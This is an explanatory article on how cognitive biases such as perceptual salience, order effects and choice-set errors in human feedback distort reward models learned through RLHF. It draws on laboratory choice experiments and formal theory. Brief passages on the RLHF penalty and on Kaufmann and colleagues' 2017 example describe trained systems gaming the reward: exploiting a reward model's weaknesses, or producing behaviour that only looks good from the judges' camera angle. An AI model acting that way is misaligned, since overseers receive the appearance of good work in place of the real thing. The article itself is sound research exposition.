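# Cognitive biases in human feedback and their effect on learned reward models

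## How systems learn what people want from their choices

Cognitive biases in human feedback are systematic errors in the judgements from which many AI systems learn their goals. A chat assistant, a household robot or a search engine can learn its goal from people's choices, on the assumption that people tend to choose what they prefer. They usually do, but they also choose options because they are eye-catching, come first, sound confident or feel familiar. A system that treats every choice as a preference will mistake the effects of these habits for what people want.

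The goal of such a system is usually expressed as a reward function, a rule that gives each outcome or answer a number for how good it is. A programmer can write this rule for a board game by giving one point for a win and nothing for a loss, but nobody knows how to write it for most of what people want from machines. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) give the example of a robot scrambling an egg. Its reward function would have to be a formula over the robot's sensor readings, and a simple formula that roughly captures the task will often reward behaviour that nobody wanted. They instead had a system learn the reward function from human feedback. A reward function learned this way is called a reward model. It is usually a neural network, and its scores are used to train or select the behaviour of another system.

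### From one choice to a trained system

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) means fitting a reward model to people's judgements and then training a system to score well on it. In reinforcement learning, a system tries something, receives a numerical score, and shifts towards whatever scored higher. Christiano and colleagues applied RLHF to simulated robots and Atari games. Contractors watched two clips of the system's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and said which they preferred, that the two were equally good, or that they could not compare them. Each answer took three to five seconds on average. A neural network learned to predict the answers, the system trained using those predictions as its reward, and contractors then compared clips of its new behaviour. Most of the tasks needed no more than five hours of human time. With about an hour, a simulated robot learned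 to do a backflip, a behaviour with no obvious reward function.

With language models, people compare pieces of text instead of clips. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives a real example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on several models. Somebody asked whether the model knew who the South African president was. Flan-T5-XXL, an older and smaller model, answered Jacob Zuma. GPT-4 answered that it was Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update, and added that political positions can change and that it is good to check the latest sources. The person chose GPT-4's reply.

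The training data from this episode contains the question, the two replies and a label showing which reply won, but not the reason it won. Ramaphosa was the right answer, but the winning reply was also longer, more polite and more careful in tone, and any of these may have helped. A single comparison can't show which of these qualities mattered. Over thousands of comparisons, a reward model learns to give higher scores to features that tend to appear in winning replies, whether or not those features made the replies good.

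*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set out the method that became standard for chat assistants. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers trained the language model GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The contractors then ranked sets of four to nine model answers to the same prompt. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, each with a winner and a loser. The researchers trained the reward model on such pairs, from about 33,000 prompts. In the final stage, reinforcement learning, the language model answered prompts from another set of about 31,000, the reward model scored each answer, and training made high-scoring answers more likely. This stage used no human labels. A penalty kept the language model from drifting far from its starting point because, as Liu and colleagues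 explain, a system trained without restraint on an imperfect reward model may exploit that model's weaknesses without getting better at the task.

A small fault in the contractors' choices can grow at this stage. The contractors compared a limited number of answers, but the reward model generalizes from their choices to answers nobody has compared, and the language model is then trained to produce answers that score well. If the contractors favored answers for being long, the trained system will tend to write long answers for everyone.

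*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes RLHF as one part of post-training, the work that turns a raw text predictor into a usable assistant. Post-training now also includes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, for tasks such as mathematics where the trainer can check whether an answer is correct. Human preferences are still used mainly for style and for qualities that are hard to quantify, where the person giving feedback also has the least to check an impression against. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimisation, skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on people's comparisons, so a bias in those choices affects them too.

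### Each kind of feedback as a choice

Besides comparing options, people can give feedback by demonstrating a task, correcting a robot's movement by hand, rating an answer on a scale, or clicking one link rather than another. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) sorts feedback into eleven classes, including emergency stops and descriptions in ordinary language.

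In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) propose interpreting nearly all of this feedback in the same way, as a choice from a set of options in which the person picks roughly the one that best serves what she wants. To apply the idea, a designer has to specify the options and the robot behaviour each one stands for, since only behaviour has a reward. In a comparison, the options are the two clips on the screen, and each stands for the behaviour it shows. In a demonstration, the options are all the ways the person could have done the task. When she pushes a robot's arm aside, they are all the pushes she could have given it.

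Switching a robot off can also be read as a choice, because the person could have left the button alone. If they leave it alone, the robot carries on with what it was going to do, and if they press it, the robot stands still from then on. From one press the robot can therefore infer that carrying on would have been worse than stopping. Studies of human trainers show that people praise and punish relative to their expectations, so Jeon and colleagues read praise as a preference for what the robot did over what the person had expected, rather than taking a +1 or a −1 as the reward itself, as a naive learner would. Even an untrodden carpet can count as feedback. If the people in the house could have walked across it and it is still pristine, they presumably chose to go around it.

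Their table does not include clicks or numerical ratings, and they claim only that the idea fits many kinds of feedback. A click fits easily because the user picked one link from those on the page. A rating fits less well because someone who gives an answer four stars out of five does not value the number itself. The learner therefore needs a further assumption about how good an answer must be to earn four stars.

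How much a choice reveals about a person's preferences depends on the alternatives. A diner who orders soup from a menu of thirty dishes reveals something about her taste, but she reveals very little if soup was the only dish left. The relevant alternatives are the choice set, meaning the options a person actually considers, which may be fewer than those available. For example, a user may read only three of the ten links on a page. In a comparison, the system has a record of the options it showed. With a demonstration or a click, it has to guess the choice set, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can make the inference worse. Even in a comparison, the options shown may differ from those considered, since a contractor may read only one of two answers properly.

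### From choices back to rewards

To work backwards from choices to rewards, a learner needs a human model: an assumption about how a person's preferences produce the choices it observes. The most widely used one is the Boltzmann-rational model. If r(c) is the reward of option c, the probability that a person picks c from a set of options is

P(c) = exp(β × r(c)) / [the sum of exp(β × r(c′)) over every option c′ in the set]

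People pick better options more often, and the odds of doing so grow exponentially with the gap in reward. The rationality parameter, β (beta), sets how reliably choices follow reward. If two options differ by 2 points of reward, a person with β = 0 chooses at random and picks the better one half the time. At β = 1 she picks it 88 per cent of the time, and at β = 3, 99.8 per cent.

With only two options the formula becomes the Bradley-Terry model, after the statisticians who published it in 1952:

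P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (r(A) − r(B))))

With β set to 1, the log odds of choosing A over B equal A's reward minus B's. Christiano and colleagues compare this to chess ratings, where the gap between two players' Elo points is used to estimate how likely one is to beat the other. Similarly, the gap between two clips' rewards is used to estimate how likely a person is to prefer one over the other.

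Fitting a reward model means adjusting its scores until this formula gives the highest possible probability to the choices people made. Each comparison raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's, with the largest changes when the current scores favoured the loser. Adding ten points to every answer's score changes no predicted choice, so only the differences between scores matter, and the scores have no natural zero. Choices alone also cannot separate β from the scale of the rewards, because doubling β has the same effect as doubling every reward. Kaufmann and colleagues note that estimating β requires calibration data for which the rewards are already known. The standard model sets β to 1.

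There is a decent argument for the Boltzmann formula. Jeon and colleagues show that if a person's choices come, on average, within some fixed margin of the best available, this is the maximum-entropy distribution, meaning the one that assumes nothing else about her. This is a problem for the study of bias because the formula has no term for influences such as the colour of a packet or the position of an answer on a screen. Anything that leads people to choose an option more often therefore has to count as reward.

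### The shopper and the peanuts

Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, illustrate the consequence with a supermarket that sells two packs of peanuts. One is expensive and has flashy packaging. The other is cheaper, looks dull and holds more peanuts. A shopper notices only the flashy pack and buys it. A robot watching her assumes that she saw both, and infers that she likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

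An example with invented numbers shows how quickly this goes wrong. Suppose the robot considers two hypotheses about the shopper and initially gives each a probability of 0.5. Under "wants cheap peanuts", the plain packet is worth 2 to her and the flashy one 0. Under "likes flashy packaging", the values are reversed. Let β be 1.

If she wants cheap peanuts, her chance of buying the flashy packet under the formula is exp(0) / (exp(0) + exp(2)), or about 0.12. If she likes flashy packaging, the chance is exp(2) / (exp(0) + exp(2)), or about 0.88. She buys the flashy packet. The robot updates its belief using Bayes' rule, which weights each hypothesis by the probability of her choice under that hypothesis. The probability that she likes flashy packaging rises from 0.5 to 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.12), which is 0.88. If the robot treats purchases as independent, each further purchase of the flashy packet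 multiplies the odds by exp(2), or about 7.39. After three purchases, the odds are about 403 to 1, a probability of 0.998.

The result changes when the calculation uses the right choice set. The shopper saw only one packet, so the chance that she would pick it was 1 whatever she likes. Both hypotheses therefore give her purchase a probability of 1, and the probability of each hypothesis stays at 0.5 however many times she buys the packet. Her purchases hold no information about which hypothesis is true, and the robot's near-certainty came from assuming the wrong choice set.

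The robot calculated correctly, but its model of the human was wrong, a fault researchers call misspecification. Freedman and colleagues sort errors about the choice set into formal classes with very different consequences.

### Random error and bias

The Boltzmann model allows for mistakes, and it handles random ones well because more data averages them out. Suppose a second shopper wants cheap peanuts and sees both packets every time but, with β = 1, still takes the flashy one on 12 per cent of her trips, through haste or carelessness. Over a hundred trips, the robot observes about 12 flashy purchases and 88 plain ones. Each flashy purchase multiplies the odds by 7.39 in favour of the wrong conclusion, and each plain one multiplies them by the same factor in favour of the right one. Because the plain purchases far outnumber the flashy ones, the robot ends up assigning a probability close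 to 1 to the correct conclusion, that she wants cheap peanuts.

The first shopper always errs in the same direction, so after ten trips the odds in favour of the false hypothesis are about 485 million to one. A cognitive bias is a systematic, directional gap of this kind between a person's choices and her true preferences. As a working definition, her "true preference" is the ranking she would give after noticing and weighing everything relevant, though it is open to dispute whether people have such a ranking at all. More data of the same kind strengthens the false conclusion. The shopper can mislead the robot even if she sometimes notices the plain packet. On the same invented numbers, if she misses it on more than about 43 per cent of her trips, flashy purchases will outnumber plain ones in the long run and the robot will settle on the wrong answer.

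A human model that allows for more error only slows this down. With β at 0.5, the robot's confidence reaches 0.95 after three flashy purchases, instead of 0.998. Christiano and colleagues instead assumed a 10 per cent chance that the person answers at random, reasoning that people still make occasional errors even when one clip is far better than the other. This is a sensible way to account for slips, but in the peanut example the robot's confidence still reaches 0.994 after three purchases. Both adjustments assume that the shopper's errors lean in no particular direction, when in fact they lean towards the flashy option.

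Something similar has happened with real feedback. Kaufmann and colleagues describe a case from 2017 in which a system learned behaviour that looked good only from the human judges' camera angle, so adding more judges with the same view would not have helped.

Agreement among people is weak evidence that their choices are unbiased. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time. The disagreement in the other 27 per cent reflects some mixture of mistakes and real differences in taste. The agreement could come from shared preferences or shared biases, and the figure doesn't distinguish between the two. Reward models are usually tested on how well they predict people's choices, which has the same limitation. When the researchers trained reward models on some of the contractors and tested them on others, the models predicted 69.6 per cent of the choices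 correctly, against 72.4 per cent for the contractors they had trained on. This is good evidence that the models had learned more than the quirks of individuals, but learning a bias that all the contractors share would also improve the score.

Several biases can affect this kind of feedback. Anchoring occurs when something a person saw earlier, such as a first price or answer, pulls her later judgements towards it. Framing occurs when a change in description alone changes a person's choice, as when the same outcome is presented once as a gain and once as a loss. Order effects come from the sequence of options or questions. For example, the start and end of a clip can influence a person's judgement more than its middle, and people are more tired by the tenth question than at the first. Preference for the familiar is the tendency to favour something because one has encountered it before.

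The shopper's case involves perceptual salience, which is how strongly an item stands out from its surroundings through brightness, colour, size or position, regardless of its value. Salience is a property of the display, and the bias is people's tendency to choose more salient items. A manufacturer can change the wrapper without changing the peanuts, so salience and value can vary separately. An experimenter can therefore keep the value of two items fixed, make one brighter, and count how many choices change.

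## Laboratory experiments on salience and choice

### Brightness against taste

Milosavljevic, Navalpakkam and colleagues (2011), in *Relative visual saliency differences induce sizable bias in consumer choice*, tested how visual salience affects choices between snacks, using crisps and chocolate bars. Seven people who had not eaten for three hours ranked 15 snacks by preference. Each then made 1,050 choices between two of the snacks, which appeared for 70 to 500 milliseconds among many other items, as in a vending machine. One snack kept its full brightness while everything else on the screen was dimmed to 65 per cent. Participants chose by looking towards the snack they wanted. At the end they ate the snack they had chosen on one randomly drawn trial, which gave them a reason to choose honestly.

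At exposures under 200 milliseconds, brightness influenced choices more than the rankings did. At longer exposures the rankings mattered more, though brightness still had a measurable effect at 500 milliseconds. In the most informative trials, a person preferred one snack but the other was brighter. When the snacks were at least seven places apart in their rankings, people chose the preferred snack more than 70 per cent of the time if they had at least 300 milliseconds to look. When the snacks were ranked closer together, people chose the brighter, less-liked one at least 40 per cent of the time.

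At the shortest exposure, 70 milliseconds, people may have chosen the brightened snack because it was the only one they had time to identify, which left one item in their choice set. *The spillover effects of attentional learning on value-based choice* (Gwinn, Leber and Krajbich, 2019) points out that brightening a picture also makes it easier to identify, and that people generally prefer an item they know to one they don't. This explanation is less plausible at half a second, where the effect was smaller.

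In *Perceptual salience influences food choices independently of health and taste preferences*, Dai, Cone and Moher (2020) tested whether salience affects choices when people can look at the options until they answer, rather than for only half a second. Fifty online participants rated 32 foods for taste from 1 to 5, then made 200 choices, each between a healthy food and an unhealthy one whose ratings differed by one point. On half the trials, one food appeared at full brightness and the rest of the display at 30 per cent. People chose the healthy food 53 per cent of the time when it was brighter, 50 per cent when neither food stood out, and 47 per cent when the unhealthy food was brighter.

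Brightness had a small effect compared with taste. People chose the healthy food 71% of the time when they had rated it a point tastier and 29% of the time when they had rated it a point less tasty. In the Bradley-Terry model, a point of taste adds about 0.90 to the log odds and brightness adds about 0.12. The bright picture therefore had about the same effect as an eighth of a taste point, though the conversion is rough because it pools people who differ.

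The effect appeared again in two more experiments. The first choices were hypothetical, so Dai and colleagues repeated the task with 31 students who knew they would receive one of the foods they picked. The rates were .61, .58 and .55, although with so few people the gap between the last two could be due to chance. In a larger experiment with 226 people, for which the researchers had fixed the sample size and analysis in advance, the rates were .57, .51 and .46. Because a computer assigned the brightness at random, the shift can't come from an unmeasured quality of the brighter foods. It also doesn't depend on the taste ratings perfectly matching what people like.

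### The attentional drift-diffusion model

The usual explanation for these results is that salient things draw people's gaze, and people tend to choose what they look at. The evidence for the first claim is fairly strong. Orquin, Lahm and Stojić (2021) pooled 122 measurements of eye movements during decisions and found that visual factors such as salience, position and size influence where people look at least as strongly as cognitive factors such as preferences.

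Krajbich, Armel and Rangel turned the second link into a formal model in 2010, the attentional drift-diffusion model. It represents a choice between two options, A and B, as a running tally of evidence that starts at zero and moves a little at each moment. While the person looks at A, the tally moves towards A by

d × (value of A − θ × value of B) + noise

and while she looks at B, it moves towards B by

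d × (value of B − θ × value of A) + noise

Here d sets how fast the tally moves, and the noise is random, so the same person may choose differently on another day. The parameter θ (theta) lies between 0 and 1 and discounts the option she is not looking at. At θ = 1, where she looks makes no difference. She chooses A when the tally reaches the threshold on A's side, and B when it reaches the threshold on B's side.

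Suppose a shopper values a plain snack at 5 and a bright one at 4, with θ = 0.5, d = 1 and, for simplicity, no noise. The tally moves ten times a second, and she decides when it reaches 12 points in either direction. While she looks at the plain snack, each step moves the tally 5 − 0.5 × 4 = 3 points towards it. While she looks at the bright one, each step moves the tally 4 − 0.5 × 5 = 1.5 points towards the bright one.

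Suppose she looks at each snack in turn for 0.3 seconds, starting with the plain one. The tally rises to 9 in favour of the plain snack, falls to 4.5, and reaches 12 when she is 0.25 seconds into her third look. She takes the plain snack, which she values more. Now suppose the bright wrapper holds her attention. She looks at the plain snack for 0.3 seconds, which again brings the tally to 9 in its favour, then looks only at the bright one. After 1.4 seconds the tally has moved 21 points, to 12 in favour of the bright snack. She takes it, although she values it less and has looked at both.

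With these values, the tally drifts towards the bright snack over a long look only if she spends more than two-thirds of that time looking at it. If she valued it at 4.5, 58 per cent would be enough. If she valued it at 2, the tally would move towards the plain snack even while she looked at the bright one, because 2 − 0.5 × 5 is negative. This fits the finding that brightness had the most effect when people's preferences were weak.

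Krajbich and colleagues tested the model by tracking people's eyes as they chose between snacks. In their review of this research, *The Art of Influencing Consumer Choices*, Bault and Rusconi (2020) report that when people liked two snacks equally, they picked the one they had looked at last about 75 per cent of the time. People were also more likely to pick a snack the longer they had looked at it, even after the researchers accounted for how much people liked it.

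The standard model discounts the value of whichever option a person isn't looking at, so it predicts that people choosing between two bad options will favour the one they look at less. If both are worth −1, for example, halving the value of the unattended one raises it to −0.5. Eum, Gonzalez and Rangel (2026), in *Attention and range-normalized sequential integration in aversive value-based choices*, tested this by tracking people's eyes as they chose between lotteries, some offering only gains and others only losses. People favoured the lottery they looked at longer by about the same amount in both cases, a result the standard model cannot produce.

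Eum and colleagues propose measuring value from a point near the worst outcome on offer, so that even a loss counts as slightly positive. They also propose adding a push towards the attended option that doesn't depend on its value. If they are right, someone choosing between two poor options is about as susceptible to bias towards the attended option as someone choosing between two good ones.

### Whether looking causes choosing

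People may also look at an option because they have begun to prefer it. Shimojo and colleagues reported in 2003 that gaze shifts towards the option a person is about to choose, a pattern they called the gaze cascade. Wedel, Pieters and van der Lans (2022), in *Modeling Eye Movements During Decision Making*, give three possible explanations for why gaze concentrates on the chosen item. The person may be forming a preference, checking the item before committing to it, or coming to like it more by looking at it.

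Correcting for attention removes a bias if looking at an option makes people more likely to choose it, but it discards evidence of what they want if they only look longer at what they already prefer. Defenders of the gaze cascade have argued that gaze and preference influence each other.

The drift-diffusion model can reproduce the cascade even if preference has no effect on gaze. Because the tally tends to move towards the item in view, it usually crosses the threshold while the person is looking at the item she will choose, so recordings show gaze gathering on that item just before the choice. Krajbich and colleagues also found that the time people spent looking at a food predicted whether they chose it but was unrelated to how much they had said they liked it. In both of Eum and colleagues' experiments, however, people spent more time looking at the better lottery. Since preference evidently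 does affect where people look in some tasks, recordings of free viewing cannot establish whether gaze affects choice. To test that, an experimenter has to move people's attention and see whether their choices follow.

*Biasing simple choices by manipulating relative visual attention* (Armel, Beaumel and Rangel, 2008) manipulated attention by controlling how long each option stayed on the screen. Pictures of two junk foods alternated, with one always shown for longer, and people were more likely to choose that one. The effect did not appear for pairs of unappealing foods. According to Bault and Rusconi, showing an item for 900 milliseconds instead of 300 in experiments of this kind raises the chance of choosing it by 6 to 11 per cent.

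But this procedure interferes with the choice it is meant to study. Gwinn and colleagues observe that a person made to look at a Coke may still be thinking about a Pepsi. Showing one item at a time also discourages direct comparison, a worry that Eum and colleagues raise about the result for unappealing foods.

Gwinn and colleagues used a gentler method, in which students searched 200 times for a letter T among twelve rotated Ls. For each student, the T appeared on the same side of the screen three times out of four. Most people never notice such a pattern, but they learn to look to that side first. The students then chose between pairs of snacks they had rated within a point of each other. Both snacks stayed on the screen, neither stood out, there was no time limit, and each snack was equally likely to appear on either side.

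In the first experiment, with about 40 students, choices were biased towards the trained side. A preregistered repeat with about 150 showed no significant bias, a third experiment gave a borderline result, and a fourth, with eye-tracking and 35 students, showed the bias again. Pooling all four, the researchers calculated a Bayes factor of 332 in favour of a bias, which conventionally counts as extreme evidence. But the pooled estimate of the bias was tiny, with people choosing the snack on the trained side about 50.8 per cent of the time instead of 50. The bias was 2.3 percentage points among the 20 per cent of students who had learned the search pattern best. Two of the experiments went on to train people towards the opposite side, and the bias then disappeared.

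In the eye-tracking data, training changed which snack people looked at first but not how long they looked at it, and the first look predicted the choice. This supports the claim that attention influences choice, but it fits poorly with the standard drift-diffusion model, in which a first look should matter mainly by adding to total looking time.

*A Meta-Analysis On the Effect of Visual Attention on Choice* (Bhatnagar and Orquin, 2020) covers 18 published and unpublished articles. The abstract of the 2022 journal version describes the evidence as "mixed and highly contended". Eum and colleagues cite the meta-analysis to support the claim that shifting attention shifts choices, but still call the causal status of attention actively contested.

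On this evidence, moving people's attention probably changes some choices between snacks they like about equally, by a percentage point or two when the method is gentle and by more when the experimenter controls what they can see. The finding that brightness affects choice does not depend on this dispute, because the researchers assigned brightness at random. Dai and colleagues did not track eye movements, so they could not tell whether brightness works through gaze, and they allow that people may instead process a brighter picture faster.

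### Salient facts and salient attributes

Standing out helped an option in the food experiments, but it can also count against one. Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017), in *The influence of attention on value integration*, showed 20 people two streams of twelve numbers side by side, at about three numbers a second, and asked which stream had the higher average. Both streams contained the same numbers, one in reverse order, so the averages were always equal. In the main condition one number was red, and the researchers told people that the colour gave no clue to the answer. People picked the stream with the red number 61 per cent of the time when that number was the highest in the stream, and 44 per cent when it was the lowest.

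Here salience gave extra weight to one piece of evidence, whether that evidence favored an option or counted against it. So a learner could not correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount from the score of every option containing something red. *The effect of visual salience on memory-based choices* reports a similar reversal. People picked a salient item more often when asked to find the match for an earlier item, and less often when asked to find the item that did not match.

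People can ignore salience when it is plainly irrelevant. In the experiments in *How top-down and bottom-up attention modulate risky choice*, people chose between a sure payment and a gamble that paid one of eight numbers on the screen, drawn at random. The researchers varied the size of the type. Large type drew people's eyes, but it influenced their choices only when it was tied to a possible payoff. The red numbers in Kunar and colleagues' streams could influence people for a similar reason, because they were part of the average even though their colour meant nothing.

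Economists also use "salience" in a sense that need not be visual. In *Salience and Consumer Choice*, Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer (2013) propose that consumers give too much weight to a product's salient attribute, such as its price or quality. An attribute is salient when, compared with its average level in the choice set, it stands out more than the product's other attributes do.

A hypothetical diner values a plain dessert at £20 and a rich one at £23. The plain dessert costs £4 and the rich one £6, so the rich one is the better choice, with a value after price of £17 against £16. But price stands out more than quality, because each price is 20 per cent from the average of £5, while each dessert's value to her is only 7 per cent from the average of £21.50. If she gives price double weight, the plain dessert scores 20 − 8 = 12 and the rich one 23 − 12 = 11, so she orders the plain one.

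At an expensive restaurant the same desserts cost £16 and £18. The difference is still £2, but each price is only about 6 per cent from the average, so quality stands out more. With double weight on quality, the rich dessert scores 28 and the other scores 24. The numbers are invented and the doubling is a simplification, but the pattern follows the theory, in which consumers lean towards the product with the higher ratio of quality to price.

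Attribute salience comes from the options' prices and qualities, not from visual features such as brightness. This makes it harder than perceptual salience to tell apart from preference. Someone watching a diner would see her refuse to pay £2 for a better dessert in one place and pay it gladly in another. Other theories of how the choice set changes an attribute's weight disagree about the direction. Somerville (2020), in *Range-Dependent Attribute Weighting in Consumer Choice*, designed a laboratory experiment to distinguish between two of them. In one, a wider range of prices makes price matter more, and in the other it makes any given difference in price seem smaller.

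### Hurry, distraction and close calls

Brightness may matter more when people are busy. Milosavljevic and colleagues had five people choose snacks while keeping a running count, adding one whenever a cross on the screen turned green and subtracting one when it turned red. Brightness had a strong influence at every exposure up to 1.5 seconds, and the influence of the rankings did not peak until 1.5 seconds, compared with 200 milliseconds in the first experiment. The comparison is loose because it rests on five people and the first experiment never showed the snacks for more than half a second.

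Dai and colleagues tested the same idea in a larger experiment. They randomly assigned 226 participants to choose normally, to choose while keeping a similar count, or to choose within 1.5 seconds. The effect of brightness did not differ detectably among the three groups, but people under the deadline followed their own ratings less closely. They chose the healthy food 60% of the time when it was the tastier one and 41% of the time when it was not, compared with 67% and 38% for people who chose normally. The deadline therefore seems to have added random error without increasing the bias.

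Differences in timescale may explain the conflict. Dai and colleagues' participants took about 0.7 seconds on average with the deadline and 1.5 seconds without it, both long enough to recognize two pictures. Some of Milosavljevic and colleagues' exposures lasted less than a tenth of a second.

*The Role of Salience in Multialternative Multiattribute Choice* (Hasan and Trueblood, 2024) tested salience using tables of facts rather than pictures of food. Ninety-six online participants made hypothetical choices among three products, mostly laptops described by processor speed and memory. When the researchers printed one laptop in a contrasting colour, people chose it more often than they did when nothing stood out. The bias appeared mainly in quick decisions. However, the researchers recorded how fast people answered without assigning them a speed, so the quick answers may have come from people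 who were not reading much.

The researchers also fitted a model to each person separately. The salient laptop had a head start for 25 of the 96 people and began at a disadvantage for 4, while the other 67 showed no clear sign of a head start. An average effect across a group of raters may therefore come mostly from a minority of them, which would have been hard for Milosavljevic and colleagues to detect with seven participants. The people with the bias sometimes passed over a laptop that was better in both respects, which suggests that they had not looked at all the information. People who said they enjoyed effortful thinking tended to choose the salient option less often, although the correlation was weak (−0.27) and came from an exploratory analysis.

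The effect of salience on choice can almost vanish when the reward is clear and the subject has had long practice and has time to look. Wu, Chen and Cai (2022), in *Neuronal Response to Reward and Luminance in Macaque LIP During Saccadic Choice*, had two monkeys choose between amounts of water, shown as numbers of squares, after looking for one to two seconds. Making the squares brighter had about the same effect on their choices as offering 2 per cent more water.

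The best-supported condition for salience to influence choice is a small difference in value between the options. Milosavljevic and colleagues observed this directly, and the drift-diffusion model explains why it should matter. The later food experiments provide little evidence about choices between options that differ widely in value, because Dai and colleagues used only pairs one taste point apart and Gwinn and colleagues used only pairs within one point on a 21-point scale.

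### From snacks to long texts

The snack experiments found the most bias when the options were about equally good. Contractors comparing two answers from a chat assistant often face a similar choice, since both answers may come from the same model. Their task is otherwise quite different, and it isn't obvious whether the differences make the bias larger or smaller.

A rater comparing two answers has minutes rather than milliseconds, which should reduce the effect of salience. In the experiments, brightness influenced choices less when people had longer to look, and a rater who reads both answers carefully has plenty of time to correct a first impression. But people recognize a chocolate bar at once and already know how it tastes, whereas a rater has to read a text to learn what it is worth. If she skims, the passages she skips can't influence her judgement, so extra time helps only if she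 uses it to read the parts that didn't catch her eye.

A person choosing between two snacks can see both at once. Rangel and colleagues found that people use peripheral vision to track the option they are not looking at, and that this helps them choose well. According to the NOMIS Foundation's *Peripheral visual information affects choice* (2023), the researchers suggest that people may be easier to influence in settings that show only one item at a time, such as online shops. Comparing two long answers is closer to that case, even when they appear side by side, because people cannot read one with peripheral vision while looking at the other.

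Gaze may also affect choice differently when the options are text. Yang and Bhatia, in *Dynamic attribute activation explains gaze biases in choice*, tracked people's eyes while they thought aloud, and argue that looking at an option shapes preference by bringing its attributes to mind. If so, a reader who dwells on a confident opening paragraph will judge the answer largely on what that paragraph makes her think of. Kunar and colleagues' experiments with number streams are probably the closest laboratory match to this task, since people had to combine many pieces of information into one judgement, but each stream lasted less than four seconds. Tracking people's eyes as they compare AI outputs is a more direct test.

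The snack experiments also had a baseline that is hard to get for text. People rated how much they liked a chocolate bar before the experimenter brightened it, so the researchers could count the choices that went against those ratings. People have to read a long answer before they can rate it, so its headings, length and tone can influence their rating even when they judge it on its own.

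## Theory: what a learner infers when it ignores attention

Attention can distort a choice in two ways. A person may fail to notice one of the options, as perhaps happened when Milosavljevic and colleagues showed people snacks for 70 milliseconds. Or the person may notice both options but examine them too superficially to see the difference that matters, and choose based on brightness, position or tone instead. Researchers have modeled both cases mathematically, and in each the learner makes wrong inferences because it assumes the person examined both options carefully.

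### The options she considered and the options the robot assumes

Freedman and colleagues formalised the case of the overlooked option with two choice sets, the person's own and the one the robot assumes she has. She picks the option in her own set that is best by her true reward. The robot then applies Bayes' rule with the Boltzmann formula, but the formula's denominator sums over the assumed set. If the sets differ, the robot compares her choice with options she never turned down.

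A robot can detect some mismatches. If the human picks something outside the robot's set, the robot has seen a choice it assumed was impossible, and Freedman and colleagues suggest that it should then revert to some safe default behaviour. They therefore study only the cases where her choice lies in both sets, which a robot could miss.

They sort these cases by how the robot's set relates to hers and by whether she considered the best option in the two sets combined. The robot's set may lie wholly inside hers, contain all of hers and more, or leave out some of her options and add others. This gives five classes rather than six, because a robot whose set lies inside hers cannot know of an option she missed. The peanut shopper falls in class B2, where the robot's set contains hers and only the robot knows about the better packet.

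To measure how much each kind of mismatch matters, they simulated all five in gridworlds, which are maps of squares that a robot crosses one at a time. Each of the four maps was 20 squares by 20, with the start in one corner, the goal in the opposite corner, and patches of lava of varying intensity in between. Reaching the goal was worth 2 points. The researchers gave the robot this value, but it had to learn from a demonstration how the person felt about lava and about each extra step. For every class and map, they drew six random pairs of choice sets from a pool of sensible paths, for 24 cases per class. The simulated person demonstrated the best path in her set. The robot learned from that path once using her real set and once using the wrong one.

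Regret here means the true reward the robot loses by using the wrong set in place of the right one. A negative figure means that the wrong set helped. The mean regrets were:

| The robot's set | She considered the best option | She overlooked the best option |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller than hers | 0.04 (A1) | impossible |
| Larger than hers | −0.04 (A2) | 0.228 (B2) |
| Overlapping with hers | −0.001 (A3) | 2.059 (B3) |

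The median regret was zero in every class, so the robot's belief was often wrong without leading it to take a worse path. Most of the total regret came from B3, and even there it came from a few cases. The largest regret among the 24 B3 cases was 24.7 points, about half the total for the class, while no B2 case had a regret above 1.64.

### Why some mismatches cost nothing on average

A false assumption about a person can sometimes help a robot learn her preferences. Suppose a walker knows three routes home and takes the best of them, which also happens to be the best of the twenty that exist. A robot that assumes she knows all twenty concludes that she prefers her route to the seventeen she has never heard of. This conclusion is true even though the assumption is false, because she would have rejected those seventeen anyway. The robot therefore learns more about her preferences than it could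 from treating her walk as a choice among three routes.

The opposite mistake loses information. If she did compare twenty routes and the robot assumes three, it misses seventeen real rejections. Freedman and colleagues proved that these gains and losses cancel exactly under certain conditions. Suppose she would pick the same option from either of two choice sets, S and L. If she chooses from L and the robot assumes S, it forms the belief that S produces, when the belief that L produces would have been correct. If she chooses from S and the robot assumes L, the two beliefs are swapped. Her feedback is the same in both cases, so whatever the robot loses in one it gains in the other. If both cases are equally likely, the expected regret is zero.

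This is why the figures for A1 and A2 are mirror images. The same reasoning applies to overlapping sets that share the best option, and their average regret was indeed close to zero.

The theorem gives little reassurance about salience, though, because it requires that she would make the same choice whichever of the two sets she saw. When a dull package hides the better product, her choice depends entirely on which set she sees, so the cancellation fails.

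Freedman and colleagues built another map to show this with a common human habit. People tend to hear the word "goal" as "end", so the simulated person considered only paths that finished at the goal square. The robot treated the goal as one feature among several, and assumed she had also considered a path that avoided the lava but never reached the goal. When she demonstrated a long route through lava, the robot inferred that she had rejected the lava-free path. This single overlooked path led to a regret of 0.666, a third of the value of reaching the goal. The robot was also less confident than it would have been if it had known which paths she considered, whereas the robot watching the shopper became more confident as its inferences went wrong.

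### How the robot comes to learn the opposite

Under the Boltzmann formula, a choice is evidence that the chosen option has a higher reward than the others in the robot's set. This evidence is most misleading when the chosen option is the worst in that set by the person's true reward, because it then favors that option over alternatives that are all better.

This complete reversal can't happen if she considered the best option, because she would have picked it. It also can't happen if she considered at least two options and the robot's set contains all of them, because the set then includes an option she rejected, which was worse than her choice. If the two sets only partly overlap, the robot's set may leave out every option she rejected and be full of better ones she never saw.

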